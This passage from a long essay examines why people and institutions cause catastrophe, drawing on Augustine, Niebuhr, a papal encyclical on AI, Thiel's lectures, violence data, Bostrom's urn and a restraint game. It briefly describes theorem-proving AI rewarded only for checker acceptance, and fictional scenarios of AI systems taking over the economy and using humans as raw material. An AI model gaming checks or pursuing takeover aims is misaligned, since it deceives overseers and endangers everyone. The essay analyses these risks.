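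Gamburd expects AI systems to produce proofs that no human could ever follow, and he says malice will not be the cause. Developers reward a system when the checking program accepts its proof, and a proof that people can understand earns nothing extra. This is a clear example of instrumental reason, because the system is trained to get proofs accepted whether or not acceptance is all that mathematicians want from a proof. But the people who train it decided what to reward, much as the managers decided where the tape should come from. They could also reward proofs that people can follow, but they would have to pay human readers to judge them, whereas the checking program costs almost nothing to run.

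## What do religious accounts of pride and power add?

The people who train a theorem-proving system choose what to reward, so others can judge that choice and blame them if it was a bad one. Heidegger's theory leaves almost no room for blame, but Christian writers on pride start from blame. They hold that people dominate others because they love power, safety or their own importance too much, and that people are responsible for this because nothing forced them to do it. Like Freud, these writers expect to find the fault in everyone, but they think people can cause a great deal of death and destruction without wanting either.

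### The lust for rule

After the Goths sacked Rome in 410, many pagans blamed it on the empire's conversion to Christianity. The North African bishop Augustine answered them in *The City of God* with a history of two "cities", meaning two kinds of people who live side by side in every state. Those in the heavenly city love God to the point of despising themselves, and its rulers and subjects serve one another. Those in the earthly city love themselves to the point of despising God, and "the princes and the nations it subdues are ruled by the love of ruling".

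The lust for rule therefore governs the conqueror as well as the people he conquers. In his preface, Augustine writes that the earthly city, though mistress of the nations, is "itself ruled by its lust of rule". A ruler driven by this lust cannot stop when he has enough power, because he was never seeking a particular amount.

A conqueror may still want good things. Augustine says that the earthly city makes war to enjoy peace, and he calls that peace a gift of God. People go wrong when they love such goods as if there were nothing better. This account of most conquerors is more believable than Freud's because it doesn't require them to enjoy destruction.

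Augustine did not blame invention either. Near the end of the book he marvels at human skill in weaving, farming, navigation and medicine, and includes poisons and engines of war in the same list. He thought the talent behind all of them was a gift that people had kept in spite of their sin. Elsewhere he retells a story in which a captured pirate tells Alexander the Great that people call him a robber because he has one small ship, and call Alexander an emperor because he has a great fleet. In this story, better equipment changes the scale of the crime and the name people give it, but not the motive.

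Augustine advises members of the heavenly city to obey the laws of the earthly one and help keep its peace, because everyone needs food and safety whatever they believe. Christians can therefore support a sensible law even if the legislators don't share their faith.

### From anxiety to pride

Reinhold Niebuhr, an American Protestant theologian, traced the lust for rule to anxiety, which he called "the internal precondition of sin" (quoted in Time's *Faith for a Lenten Age*). In his account, people are animals with short lives and many needs, but they can also step back from their situation and see how exposed they are. Anxiety about this is not yet a sin, because a person with enough faith could live with it, but most people try to make themselves secure instead. Religion Online's *Man the Sinner* explains that Niebuhr thought being both limited and free gives people the occasion to sin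 but does not cause them to.

Providence (2021) lists three kinds of pride that Niebuhr thought result from anxiety. Pride of power leads people to seek security by dominating others, pride of knowledge leads them to mistake a partial view for the final truth, and pride of virtue leads them to mistake their own standards for God's. Niebuhr also traced people's greatest creative work to this anxiety, so on his account it could lead the same nation to build both hospitals and missiles.

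Niebuhr's theory resembles Herz's account of frightened neighbours who arm against one another, but it makes a different prediction. Herz's states should relax once they have good evidence that their neighbours have disarmed. Niebuhr's anxious people would relax only a little, because they would still fear death and because people who gain power also have more to lose. The United States after the Cold War offers some support for both theories. It cut its military spending by roughly a third, as Herz would expect, but it still spent far more than any other country when it had no comparable rival, which fits Niebuhr's view.

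The philosopher Morton White attacked Niebuhr's theory in *Original Sin, Natural Law, and Politics* (1956). Niebuhr had admitted that it seems absurd to say people sin inevitably and are still responsible, and White pointed out that Niebuhr dropped the word "seems" in other passages. It is hard to see how anyone deserves blame for something nobody can avoid.

One reading of "inevitably" avoids the contradiction. Suppose a woman gives in to one temptation in a hundred and meets five hundred in her life. The chance that she resists them all is 0.99^500, or about 0.7 per cent. She will almost certainly do wrong at some point, although she could have resisted each time. Niebuhr probably wanted a stronger claim, since he thought that pride is present even in people's best actions. But the weaker claim is enough for anyone designing an institution, who has to plan for many people facing many temptations.

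### Why groups behave worse

In *Moral Man and Immoral Society*, Niebuhr (1932) argues that nations, races and classes behave less morally than the individuals in them, though he admits in his introduction that the title puts the contrast too strongly. Part of his explanation is that a group can use its members' virtues for selfish ends. A soldier may unselfishly die for his country while it uses his sacrifice to take somebody else's land. Much the same could happen in a company whose engineers give up their evenings for one another. According to Religion Online's *The Making of a Christian Realist*, Niebuhr thought this collective egoism more persistent than the selfishness of any one person.

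He also doubted that knowledge would cure it. He wrote that reason is always, to some degree, "the servant of interest in a social situation". Clever people with something to protect will use their intelligence to justify protecting it, so more schooling may only make their justifications more persuasive. Law & Liberty's *Reinhold Niebuhr, Christian Democratic Realist* notes that he accepted some connection between knowledge and virtue. He thought it was too weak to keep the peace between large groups, which rarely let moral scruples override what they take to be their interest.

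Groups do occasionally make sacrifices for moral reasons. In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), the political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that Britain's sixty-year campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost it nearly 2 per cent of its national income every year. A group can also do some things that are difficult for a lone person, such as appointing an auditor it can't easily dismiss. Niebuhr himself argued that democracy is necessary because people are inclined to injustice.

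### Babel and Jerusalem

Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, sets out Catholic teaching on AI. He signed it on 15 May 2026, choosing the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's response to the factories and slums of the industrial revolution. *Magnifica Humanitas* opens with a choice between "a new Tower of Babel" and a city where God and humanity live together (Leo XIV, 2026, para. 1, Vatican English text). Leo XIV contrasts Babel with the rebuilding of Jerusalem.

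In Genesis, the builders of Babel want to make a name for themselves because they are afraid of being scattered, which matches Niebuhr's theory of pride. In the Book of Nehemiah, the people of Jerusalem repair their ruined wall family by family, many of them opposite their own houses. Both groups use technology, but they differ in why they build and who takes part. Nehemiah's builders also carried weapons, however, because their neighbours had threatened to attack. Even people who build for good reasons may have dangerous rivals, and appealing to the builders' motives does not remove that danger.

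Leo denies that technology is inherently evil, but he does not call it neutral. He says it takes on the character of those who devise, finance and use it. So he accepts both that a tool serves its user's motives and that its makers' motives can remain in the design. His mention of finance is useful because many critics of technology write about inventors and users but forget investors. A company that earns its money from advertising has a reason to build an assistant that keeps people talking, even if none of its engineers wants that.

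Chapter three, whose title begins "Technology and dominance", discusses what popes call the technocratic paradigm, the habit of judging everything by efficiency, control and technical power. Leo's predecessor Francis had described it in *Laudato Si'* (2015). He wrote of a person who uses logical procedures to gain control over an external object (paragraph 106), and complained that the economy accepts every technical advance with a view to profit (paragraph 109). Much of this resembles the secular criticism of instrumental reason, but a pope can also say that the people concerned should repent, which Heidegger could not.

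In the same chapter Leo discusses transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits such as ageing by technical means, and posthumanism, which looks beyond the human altogether. He contrasts both with a "more than human" life that comes from God's grace, and he ends the chapter with "Two cities and two loves", a discussion named after Augustine's idea. Readers without his faith will probably find this part the least convincing. Someone can want to live to 120 without wanting to rule anybody. Suspecting a link between the two makes more sense when a few people could buy the extra years and use them to hold on to power.

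Chapter five moves from individuals to what Leo calls the "culture of power", in which he includes the normalisation of war, the use of AI in weapons, the weakening of cooperation between states and a "supposed political realism". Calling it a culture implies that people learn it and pass it on, so his diagnosis is closer to Marcuse's idea of a socially shaped drive than to Freud's instinct.

Leo also wants AI to be "disarmed". He seems to mean more than taking AI out of weapons, since in the same chapter he writes of a need to disarm words. A disarmed AI would then be one that people no longer used to overpower each other, in war or in markets. This aim is attractive but vague. An inspector can check whether a drone chooses its own targets much more easily than whether a company is using a model to overpower its customers.

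The remedies Leo asks for are mostly ordinary ones:

- clear responsibility and transparency in how people govern AI
- an "educational alliance" in which schools have the central part
- protection against digital dependency and control
- diplomacy and multilateralism, which he calls a necessity

He also asks people to pray, revive dialogue and look at things from the victims' side. A diplomat could make most of his recommendations without relying on the doctrine of original sin.

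Still, Leo's diagnosis does affect his remedies. Someone who blamed ignorance alone might put the best-informed experts in charge of AI without oversight. His remedies suit someone who expects experts to want power as much as anybody else. He also relies on subsidiarity, the Catholic principle that a larger body should not take over what a smaller one can do for itself. That principle counts against any plan to put everything under one wise authority. It fits less easily with his call for stronger international cooperation, though a supporter can answer that subsidiarity lets larger bodies do what smaller ones can't, such as negotiate a ban on autonomous weapons.

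Leo calls for "a healthy realism", but Niebuhr would have asked why any powerful state should listen. If a culture of power has shaped governments, they are unlikely to accept limits just because a pope recommends them. They might accept limits that also served their interests, as many did with the ozone treaty.

### Thiel's reversal

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir, started from the same Christian tradition and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. In four private lectures in San Francisco in September and October 2025, he spoke about the Antichrist, the deceiver whom many Christians expect to rule before the end of the world. His main claim, according to AFP's *Tech billionaire Thiel says Greta Thunberg servant of 'Antichrist'* (2025), which relies on recordings that The Washington Post reviewed, was that people who want to limit technology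 threaten to bring about global totalitarian rule. He called the Swedish climate activist Greta Thunberg and critics of AI "legionnaires of the Antichrist".

Thiel's underlying argument is more reasonable than the name-calling. People fear nuclear war, a ruined climate and dangerous AI. These dangers cross borders, so only an authority with worldwide reach could be sure of preventing them. It would have to watch every laboratory and large computer, and nobody could move abroad to escape it. A person who wanted to rule the world would therefore do better to promise safety than to threaten conquest. Thiel told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in June 2025 that the Antichrist would come to power by talking constantly about Armageddon. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) calls the lectures "surprisingly libertarian" because so much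 of them concerns government overreach and a one-world state.

Fortune (2026) reports that in March 2026 Thiel repeated the lectures near the Vatican, where they met institutional opposition, and that he has co-written two essays on the theme for the religious journal First Things.

Thiel is right that a permanent world tyranny would be an existential catastrophe, and that frightened people give up freedoms too easily. Niebuhr also distrusted plans for a world state, but he expected them to fail, whereas Thiel fears they would succeed. *The Illusion of World Government* (1949) argues that nobody can create a government by decree where no community exists to support it.

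Thiel's argument wrongly assumes that some restraint leads to total control. The ozone treaty restricts what factories worldwide may make, but in almost forty years it has not become a world government, and its members can withdraw. Limits on AI might need closer inspection than limits on CFCs, because people can copy and hide software. That is a good reason to design the inspection carefully, with courts and time limits, but it doesn't show that every limit leads to tyranny.

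Thiel also has to explain why the lust for rule would affect regulators but not the founders of technology companies, an exception Augustine did not make. A firm with much more capable AI than anyone else might dominate people as thoroughly as an international agency could, and those people would have no vote on how it was run. If Thiel and Leo are both right about pride, the sensible question about any powerful body, public or private, is whether the people under it can contest what it does.

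### What an unbeliever can keep

All these writers claim or imply that power and interest distort the judgement of those who hold them. A reader who rejects God, the devil and the Antichrist can still accept this claim, and unlike original sin, it can be tested.

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), by Linda Babcock and colleagues, reports a good test of the part about interest. Pairs of students read the same papers from a real Texas lawsuit, in which an injured motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000. One student played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Each privately guessed what a judge had awarded, with a bonus for a close guess, and then they tried to agree on a settlement, with delay costing them both money. Among pairs who learned their roles before reading the papers, 28 per cent failed to settle. Among those who learned their roles afterwards, 6 per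 cent failed, and the two students' guesses were much closer together.

The students had no reason to lie in their private guesses, since a wrong guess lost them the bonus. They had apparently read the evidence in their own favour without noticing. They were assigned their roles at random only an hour earlier, so the bias can't have come from a selfish character. Niebuhr's remark about reason serving interest looks right, even for interests as small as these. The experiment's main limit is that the students had something to gain but no power over anyone, so it supports only half of the claim.

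This half is already a problem for the error view. Ignorant people should sometimes overrate a danger and sometimes underrate it, while people with an interest in the outcome should make mistakes that mostly suit them. More evidence may not correct those mistakes if the same people interpret it. Robert Kehoe's decades of reassuring research for the lead industry fit this pattern.

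## How common is the wish to destroy, and how common need it be?

Freud and Augustine both thought the fault they described is present in everyone, but neither collected data. Researchers have since counted killings among animals and deaths in war, and have asked thousands of people whether they would like to see society burn. The results give some idea of how many people want to destroy, but how dangerous those people are depends on what they can get hold of.

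### Killing among mammals

*The phylogenetic roots of human lethal violence* (Gómez, Verdú and colleagues, 2016) predicts how often humans kill one another, using only their evolutionary relationship to other mammals. The team collected causes of death for 1,024 mammal species and calculated the share of deaths caused by members of the same species, including infanticide and cannibalism as well as fights between adults. The average was 0.3 per cent, and about six species in ten had no such deaths recorded. Related species tended to have similar rates, so the team could use the mammals' family tree to predict that 2 per cent of human deaths would be caused by other humans.

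The team then compared this figure with records from more than 600 human populations, from the Palaeolithic to the present. Prehistoric bands and tribes had rates close to it. The rate was higher than predicted in chiefdoms, which often fought over territory and status, and lower than predicted in states. Gómez and colleagues conclude that humans have inherited a tendency toward violence, which culture can strengthen or weaken.

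Their critics accept many of the numbers but not this conclusion. The anthropologist Brian Ferguson, whose comments appear in John Horgan's *War Scholar Critiques New Study of Roots of Violence*, objects that an inherited ability to kill is very different from an inherited tendency to do it, and counting deaths cannot show which one people have. Agustín Fuentes (2016), in *The Origin of Human Lethal Violence*, points out that the rate stayed at about 2 per cent for most of the human past and rose when societies became more unequal and politically complex. He therefore thinks the data better support a social cause. Ferguson puts the rate for chiefdoms at 8 or 9 per cent. The biologist Mark Pagel, who reviewed the study favourably, also acknowledged that the rates changed too quickly for genes to explain.

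Adding up different kinds of killing can also mislead. Majolo, Wakes and Ruta (2026), in *Origins of violence*, separated five kinds of aggression in 100 primate species, including humans. Infanticide occurred in 65 per cent of them, but adults killed adults from other groups in only 22 per cent. A species can therefore have a high overall rate of killing mainly because its males kill infants, which is weak evidence about war. Species whose adults killed within their own group were also more likely to kill outsiders, but species that quarrelled a lot were not clearly more likely to kill. The estimates are uncertain, partly because for most species we know only whether anyone has seen killing, not how often it happens. Still, they are evidence against the idea that quarrels and killings draw on a single store of aggression.

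If violence caused 2 per cent of deaths, that is awkward for anyone who believes that civilisation ruined a peaceful species, but also for anyone who thinks humans are bent on destruction, since 98 per cent of deaths had other causes. Closely related species can also differ a great deal in how violent they are. Chimpanzees and bonobos are equally closely related to humans. Chimpanzees sometimes gang up to kill their neighbours, but Ferguson notes that nobody has recorded a bonobo killing another bonobo.

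### Hot and cold aggression

In *Two types of aggression in human evolution*, the British primatologist Richard Wrangham (2017) tries to explain why humans resemble both bonobos and chimpanzees. He distinguishes reactive aggression, a heated response to a threat or an insult, from proactive aggression, which is planned and has a goal. He thinks humans are low in reactive aggression, like bonobos, and high in proactive aggression, like chimpanzees. Strangers on a crowded train hardly ever attack each other, but some of them may work for an air force that plans bombing raids months ahead.

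In an interview with the Harvard Gazette (2019), Wrangham says that proactive and reactive aggression involve the same parts of the brain but different connections between them, so natural selection can change one without the other. Breeders can produce rats with more proactive aggression and less reactive aggression. His book *The Goodness Paradox* (2019) suggests how this could have happened in humans. Once people could talk, the weaker men in a group could agree to kill a bully. Hot-tempered men would then have left fewer descendants, while men who were good at planning a killing together would have done well. The theory is ingenious, but there is little direct evidence of how often early humans executed anyone.

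The main objection to the distinction came earlier, from the psychologists Brad Bushman and Craig Anderson, who argued in *Psychological Review* in 2001 that it had "outlived its usefulness" for human aggression. Many acts have several motives. A man who broods for months over an insult, then kills his rival and takes his money, has acted from anger, by plan and for profit. *Neuropsychological assessment of aggressive offenders* adds that both types of aggression can occur in the same person. This is a good reason not to sort criminals into two types. It is a weaker objection to Wrangham's argument, which mainly requires two tendencies that can grow or shrink separately, since these can still combine in one crime.

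If Wrangham is right, people's everyday good manners offer little reassurance, because making a weapon takes planning and a calm person plans better than an angry one. But evolution could only have favoured planned violence that helped attackers pass on their genes. Chimpanzees usually attack when they greatly outnumber their victim and run little risk. An attack that killed the attacker's own children would harm the attacker's chances of passing on genes about as much as any act could. The evidence from evolution therefore gives some reason to expect that people will use new weapons for conquest, but very little reason to expect that many of them want to kill everyone.

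### The argument about war

Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence of nearly every kind has declined over the long run. He estimated that war caused around 15 per cent of deaths in societies without a state, and a few per cent at most in modern states, even counting the two world wars. In western Europe the murder rate fell from dozens per 100,000 people a year in the late Middle Ages to about one. Pinker attributes the decline to governments, trade, literacy and sympathy for a wider range of people.

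The oldest part of this curve is the weakest. If prehistoric people killed each other at the rate that Gómez and colleagues found, Pinker's starting point is several times too high. *Conflict, violence, and warfare among early farmers in Northwestern Europe* makes nearly the opposite criticism. It argues from skeletons that the Neolithic was not peaceful in that region, and says that Pinker almost leaves the period out. Both criticisms could be right, since violence may have varied a great deal among prehistoric peoples.

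Other critics question the recent part. A few enormous wars caused most war deaths, so an average over quiet decades can be badly misleading. In *On the Statistical Properties and Tail Risk of Violent Conflicts* (2016), Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb studied two thousand years of wars, allowing for unreliable historical reports. They estimated that the true average size of the largest wars is considerably greater than the recorded average, because the worst possible wars are so rare that they may not have happened yet. They also found no trend in the time between very large wars. Gaps of about a century are normal, so seventy years without such a war do not prove that they have become less frequent.

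In *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset used data on wars between states from 1823 to 2003 to build models in which the risk of war never changes. The models often produced periods as peaceful as the one since 1945 and just as long, and others as violent as the thirty years before it. He calculated that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before anyone could confidently call it a trend.

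This doesn't rule out a change. *Statistical Sightings of Better Angels* (2020), by Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Mokleiv Nygård, looked at the sizes of all the wars, not only the largest, and found a change for the better after the Second World War. The objections also don't apply to the fall in murder, because murders are frequent and each kills few people, so a trend shows up quickly.

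Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026), a summary from the research programme that keeps the most widely used records of armed conflict, counts 65 conflicts involving states in 2025, the most since records began in 1946. Eight of them were between states, also a record, up from two in 2023. Organised violence killed about 244,600 people in 2025, up from almost 160,000 in 2024 (Davies, Pettersson and Sollenberg, *Journal of Peace Research*) and more than three times the 2019 figure of almost 75,600 (Pettersson and Öberg, 2020, *Organized violence, 1989–2019*). A large part of the latest increase came from the massacre of civilians in Sudan.

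Even so, organised violence caused only about 0.4 per cent of the roughly 62 million deaths worldwide that year. Adding ordinary murders, of which there are usually about 450,000 a year, brings the total to just over 1 per cent. That is still below the 2 per cent Gómez and colleagues predicted for humans from related species.

A real decline in violence would refute one version of the drive view, in which people have to discharge a fixed amount of it, but not a drive that institutions can hold in check, which Pinker himself believes in. A bad year like 2025 may only mean that some of those checks have failed, or that rivals have become more afraid of one another, so it does not show that an ancient urge has returned. And because a country with hardly any murders could still contain someone who would like to kill everybody, we can learn little about the most extreme people from a low average.

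### "Just let them all burn"

Political scientists have tried to measure something close to this wish. Michael Bang Petersen, Mathias Osmundsen and Kevin Arceneaux introduced the "need for chaos" in a 2018 working paper about why people share hostile political rumours. *Initial examination of the Need for Chaos (Revised) Scale in German* quotes a later definition of it as a desire for a new beginning through "the destruction of order and established structures". The researchers asked people how far they agreed with statements such as these:

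- I think society should be burned to the ground.
- We cannot fix the problems in our social institutions, we need to tear them down and start over.
- I fantasize about a natural disaster wiping out most of humanity such that a small group of people can start all over.
- Sometimes I just feel like destroying beautiful things.

Researchers surveyed more than 5,000 Americans and about 1,300 Danes. About 24 per cent of the Americans agreed that society should be burned to the ground. About 40 per cent agreed that people need to tear down their institutions and start over, and about the same share said that when they thought about political and social institutions, they couldn't help thinking "just let them all burn".

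A larger team that included Petersen and Arceneaux then ran representative surveys in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, and published the results as *Some People Just Want to Watch the World Burn* (2021). The team found that some people who score high on the scale want to destroy in order to rebuild, while others seem to enjoy destruction for its own sake. Only the second group fits the drive view well, because people in the first may simply have a low opinion of the institutions they want to replace, such as parliament.

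The researchers describe the need for chaos as a state of mind, rather than a fixed trait, that develops when people who care a lot about status feel that society has rejected them. Some who already have a high position develop it when they think they are about to lose that position. This is closer to Fromm's and Marcuse's accounts of destructiveness than to Freud's, because it suggests that the need for chaos could be more or less common in a society.

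Agreeing with a statement in a survey is also a long way from intending to act on it. Agreeing takes almost no effort, and "burned to the ground" is an ordinary way to express disgust. People who fantasise about a natural disaster don't imagine doing the killing themselves, and they presumably imagine surviving. If 24 per cent of American adults, or about 60 million people, really meant to burn society down, little of it would be left. The researchers mostly used the scale to predict whether people would share hostile rumours online, which is unpleasant but takes much less commitment than murder.

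Surveys are especially unreliable for measuring rare attitudes, because a few people tick boxes at random or as a joke. In 2022 the Pew Research Center asked members of an opt-in online panel whether they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, and twelve per cent of the adults under 30 said yes. If one person in a million wants to destroy humanity, no ordinary survey can measure that share, because false answers will outnumber true ones thousands of times over.

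Better evidence comes from the few groups that have tried. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, whose leader preached that the world was about to end in war, recruited trained scientists and had a lot of money. In 1993 its members sprayed anthrax from the roof of their building in Tokyo. Nobody died, because they had used a harmless strain meant for vaccines. In 1995 they released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo underground, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. They hoped to disrupt a police raid, but they also wanted to cause mass death and lacked the competence to do it.

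### When one person is enough

Suppose that N people have the means to cause a global catastrophe, and that each of them causes one in any given year with probability p. One person refrains for a year with probability 1 − p. If they all act independently, everyone refrains for T years with probability (1 − p)^(NT). The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^(NT).

If a million people have access and each has a one in 10 million chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the chance that one occurs is about 9.5 per cent in one year and 63 per cent in ten, even though practically everyone who knew these people would rightly describe them as harmless. Halving either the number of people with access or each person's likelihood of acting lowers the ten-year figure to about 39 per cent. This is because, when the individual probability is small, the risk depends almost entirely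 on the number of people multiplied by the yearly probability and the number of years. To keep the risk below 1 per cent for a century with the same million people, each person's yearly probability would have to be no more than about one in 10 billion.

Nobody knows the value of p, but airline pilots offer a rough comparison. A pilot can kill a few hundred people on almost any working day, and doctors examine pilots regularly. Investigators concluded that pilots deliberately crashed a Mozambican airliner in 2013 and a Germanwings airliner in 2015, and many people suspect the same of two crashes in the late 1990s. If the world had about 200,000 airline pilots in an average year from 1997 to 2015, there was one such crash for every one to two million years of pilots' work, which is five to ten times the rate in the example.

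The comparison probably exaggerates the danger. A pilot needs only a few minutes' resolve, whereas someone making a pathogen would have to work for months without changing their mind or arousing suspicion. Most suicidal people also don't want to harm anyone else. But the crashes show that one in 10 million is not an absurdly pessimistic guess.

### Where the formula can mislead

The formula assumes that the million people act independently, but real attackers often work in groups. The police may stop all twenty members of a sect at once, or their leader may call off the attack. If would-be destroyers cluster in this way, there are fewer independent attempts than people, and the risk is lower. However, a group can do things that one person can't, and a failed attack may inspire others.

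The formula also gives everyone the same p every year, though almost everyone with access would have a p of practically zero and a handful would have a much higher one. This makes little difference if the average stays the same, unless somebody is very likely to act. Uncertainty about the average matters more. Suppose the average is equally likely to be zero or two in 10 million. Our best guess would still be one in 10 million, but the chance of a catastrophe within ten years would be about 43 per cent instead of 63. Using a single best guess for p therefore overstates the danger when the true value is uncertain.

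Finally, the formula assumes that defences never improve. If vaccines, filters or alert colleagues stopped nine attempts in ten, the ten-year risk in the example would fall from 63 per cent to about 9.5 per cent. Failed attacks also teach people where they are vulnerable, so the error view is partly useful even against someone who causes harm on purpose. But attackers can learn from failures too, and access may spread faster than defences do.

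### How long do civilisations last?

In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), the physician John Sotos applies the same formula to every civilisation that might exist. He wanted to know how long a civilisation able to send signals between the stars could expect to survive once many of its members could end it. If E is the number of people or governments with the means to end it, and P is each one's yearly probability of using them, the civilisation has an even chance of ending within about 0.7/(E × P) years. With the figures in the earlier example, that is seven years.

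Sotos puts E for the Earth at about two when he was writing, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. He expects biotechnology to raise it, because people will keep developing ways to alter living cells to cure diseases, and the same methods can cause them. To estimate how many people might be able to use a future technique, he searched a medical research database for papers on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. He found more than 1.5 million authors' names, almost 180,000 of them on five or more papers. If new methods gave 10,000 people the means, and P were one in 10 million, the chance of civilization ending would reach 1 per cent in about ten years.

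He also imagines a world in which 200,000 hospitals employ a million people to write genetic programs for individual cancer patients and deliver them in viruses. Keeping the risk to 1 per cent over ten years would then require P to be below one in a billion, which he calls "perhaps an impossibility, given human nature".

The count of authors is the weakest part of the argument. Writing about genetic techniques doesn't mean someone can end civilisation, and Sotos admits that far fewer people were engineering artificial organisms. The technique he has in mind did not exist. An attacker would also have to produce and spread the organism, and Aum Shinrikyo, despite having scientists, failed with a germ that people had studied for over a century.

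Sotos has better answers to the objection that someone will find a defence. People would need to detect the attack, identify the agent, develop a remedy and give it to perhaps billions of patients before the disease had spread too far. Each new disease might need its own remedy, so the danger could last for a very long time even if researchers defeated every threat within a year. Someone would also have to make the right decision quickly, so an attacker could target the government instead of the population.

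He makes one technical error in saying that any spread of values around the average P shortens a civilisation's expected survival. This is true when the civilisation's members differ from one another, but false when we don't know the average, as the example with the even chance shows.

Sotos suggests that his model could explain why astronomers have found no other civilisations. If half of all civilisations survive a given period, only one in 10^24 would survive about eighty such periods, and 10^24 is roughly his figure for the number of stars in the visible universe. But astronomers would also find nothing if life hardly ever began, so their failure to find anyone is not evidence that civilisations destroy themselves. Destruction in his model also need not be malicious. P includes accidents, stupidity and badly designed equipment as well as hatred and lust for power, so someone who holds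 the error view could accept all of the mathematics.

### Bostrom's urn

Nick Bostrom makes a more general argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks people have avoided drawing one through luck rather than care, and they cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

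Bostrom's main example is an imaginary history in which nuclear weapons turn out to be easy to make. Real ones need uranium or plutonium that only large, expensive plants can produce. The physicists of the 1930s did not choose this and could not have known it in advance. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Most people would not have done it, but the few who would might have destroyed cities.

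The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three parts. Governments cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns. States cannot reliably solve problems that require all of them to cooperate. And people's motives vary so widely that some people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

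Bostrom describes other dangers besides nuclear weapons that are easy to make. In one, two powerful states each have a strong reason to strike first. In another, millions of people each do a little damage because it suits them, as with carbon emissions, and the total is ruinous. In a third, an experiment that everyone believed safe destroys everything. Easy weapons lead to disaster only if somebody wants destruction, but bad incentives are enough for the first strike and the emissions, and a mistake is enough for the experiment. He therefore concludes that a civilisation can be vulnerable to all three causes at once, and that removing one may not save it.

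The obvious weakness is that nobody knows whether the urn contains a black ball. The hypothesis is hard to test before it is too late, because it fits both a long run without one and a long run of near misses. But if such a technology exists, the argument about the residual is hard to reject. There is no known way to make everyone peaceable, so safety would depend on limiting access, building defences or watching people very closely. (Bostrom's suggestions about surveillance are a matter for governance.) For this danger, it hardly matters whether the wish to destroy comes from instinct, humiliation or preaching.

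### Whose intent?

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways AI might lead to the deaths of all or nearly all humans by who, if anyone, meant to kill. Each case goes into the first of five classes that fits it. A case counts as intentional if it begins with an intent to kill someone, even if nobody meant to kill everyone. Critch and Tsimerman illustrate each class with a short fictional story. The last column of the table compares these stories with the three views.

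| Who intends to kill? | How people die in the story | View it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Machines take over the economy, solar panels replace farms, and people starve. | Incentive view, with some error |
| States | Automated drone fleets answer one another's attacks until the war is worldwide. | Incentive view |
| Institutions | A robotics company in conflict with governments releases a pathogen and keeps the vaccine for its staff. | Incentive view |
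| Individuals | Small groups rehearse an attack in simulated worlds, then carry it out. | Drive view, in part |
| AI systems | Systems that run companies no longer need people, and use them as raw material. | Depends on how the systems came to have that aim |

Critch and Tsimerman offer the stories as possibilities to avoid and give no probabilities, so the table can't show which cause is most likely. It does show that "intentional" covers much more than a wish to destroy humanity. The robotics company kills almost everyone, but its leaders are desperate and want something to bargain with.

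Even the individuals who want to destroy humanity do not all fit the drive view. Critch and Tsimerman list four motives for them. Some want to punish humanity for genocide, oppression or damage to the environment, some to make way for AI without human flaws, and some to end suffering by ending human life. Augustine would recognize only the fourth group, who see killing everyone as the greatest expression of their own dominance. The other three think they are doing right, as Becker would have expected. The rare destroyer among a million laboratory workers may therefore be someone unusually upset by other people's pain, and a search for cruelty alone could miss that person.

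The story about states doesn't require anyone who wishes to destroy. Leaders tighten their automated defences to look firm in negotiations, and the machines turn a minor border violation into a war. By the time the leaders want to stop, each is afraid of looking weak.

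## Can rivals bring about a disaster that none of them wants?

The leaders in the drone story fit the incentive view, but from outside they would look a lot like leaders who want to dominate, because neither kind stops. A simple game helps tell the two kinds apart.

### A game of restraint

Suppose two rivals, A and B, are developing a dangerous technology, and each must either hold back or race. The numbers in this game are invented for illustration, and higher numbers are better.

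| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4 each | A gets 1, B gets 3 |
| **A races** | A gets 3, B gets 1 | 2 each |

Both do best if both hold back. Racing alone brings a lead, but also enough danger that the racer gets 3 instead of 4.

Now suppose that each rival also cares about being ahead. Let d be the weight it puts on its lead, so that it values an outcome at

own payoff + d × (own payoff − other's payoff).

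A cannot be sure what B will do. Let q be the chance, in A's opinion, that B will hold back. Then A's two choices are worth

holding back: 4q + (1 − 2d)(1 − q)

racing: (3 + 2d)q + 2(1 − q).

The value of holding back minus the value of racing is 2q − 1 − 2d, so holding back is better only if q is at least 0.5 + d.

If d is 0, A should hold back whenever it thinks B is at least as likely as not to do the same. If A races anyway, it does so because it distrusts B. This distrust may be an error that good evidence about B could correct. But it can also be self-fulfilling, because B is making the same calculation about A. Both then race, and each can cite the other's racing as proof that its distrust was justified.

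At d = 0.25, q must reach 0.75, so A needs much more trust if it has a moderate wish to be ahead. A rival with d above 0.5 would race even against a partner it trusted completely, because racing alone is worth more to it than 4.

The next case sets d back to 0 and raises the lone racer's payoff from 3 to 5, perhaps because the first company to finish takes the whole market. Racing now gives each rival one point more than holding back, whatever the other does (5 instead of 4, or 2 instead of 1). Both therefore race and get 2 each when they could have had 4, even though neither wants to be ahead for its own sake and neither has misunderstood anything. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't help here, but a penalty of more than 1 point for racing makes holding back the better choice for both.

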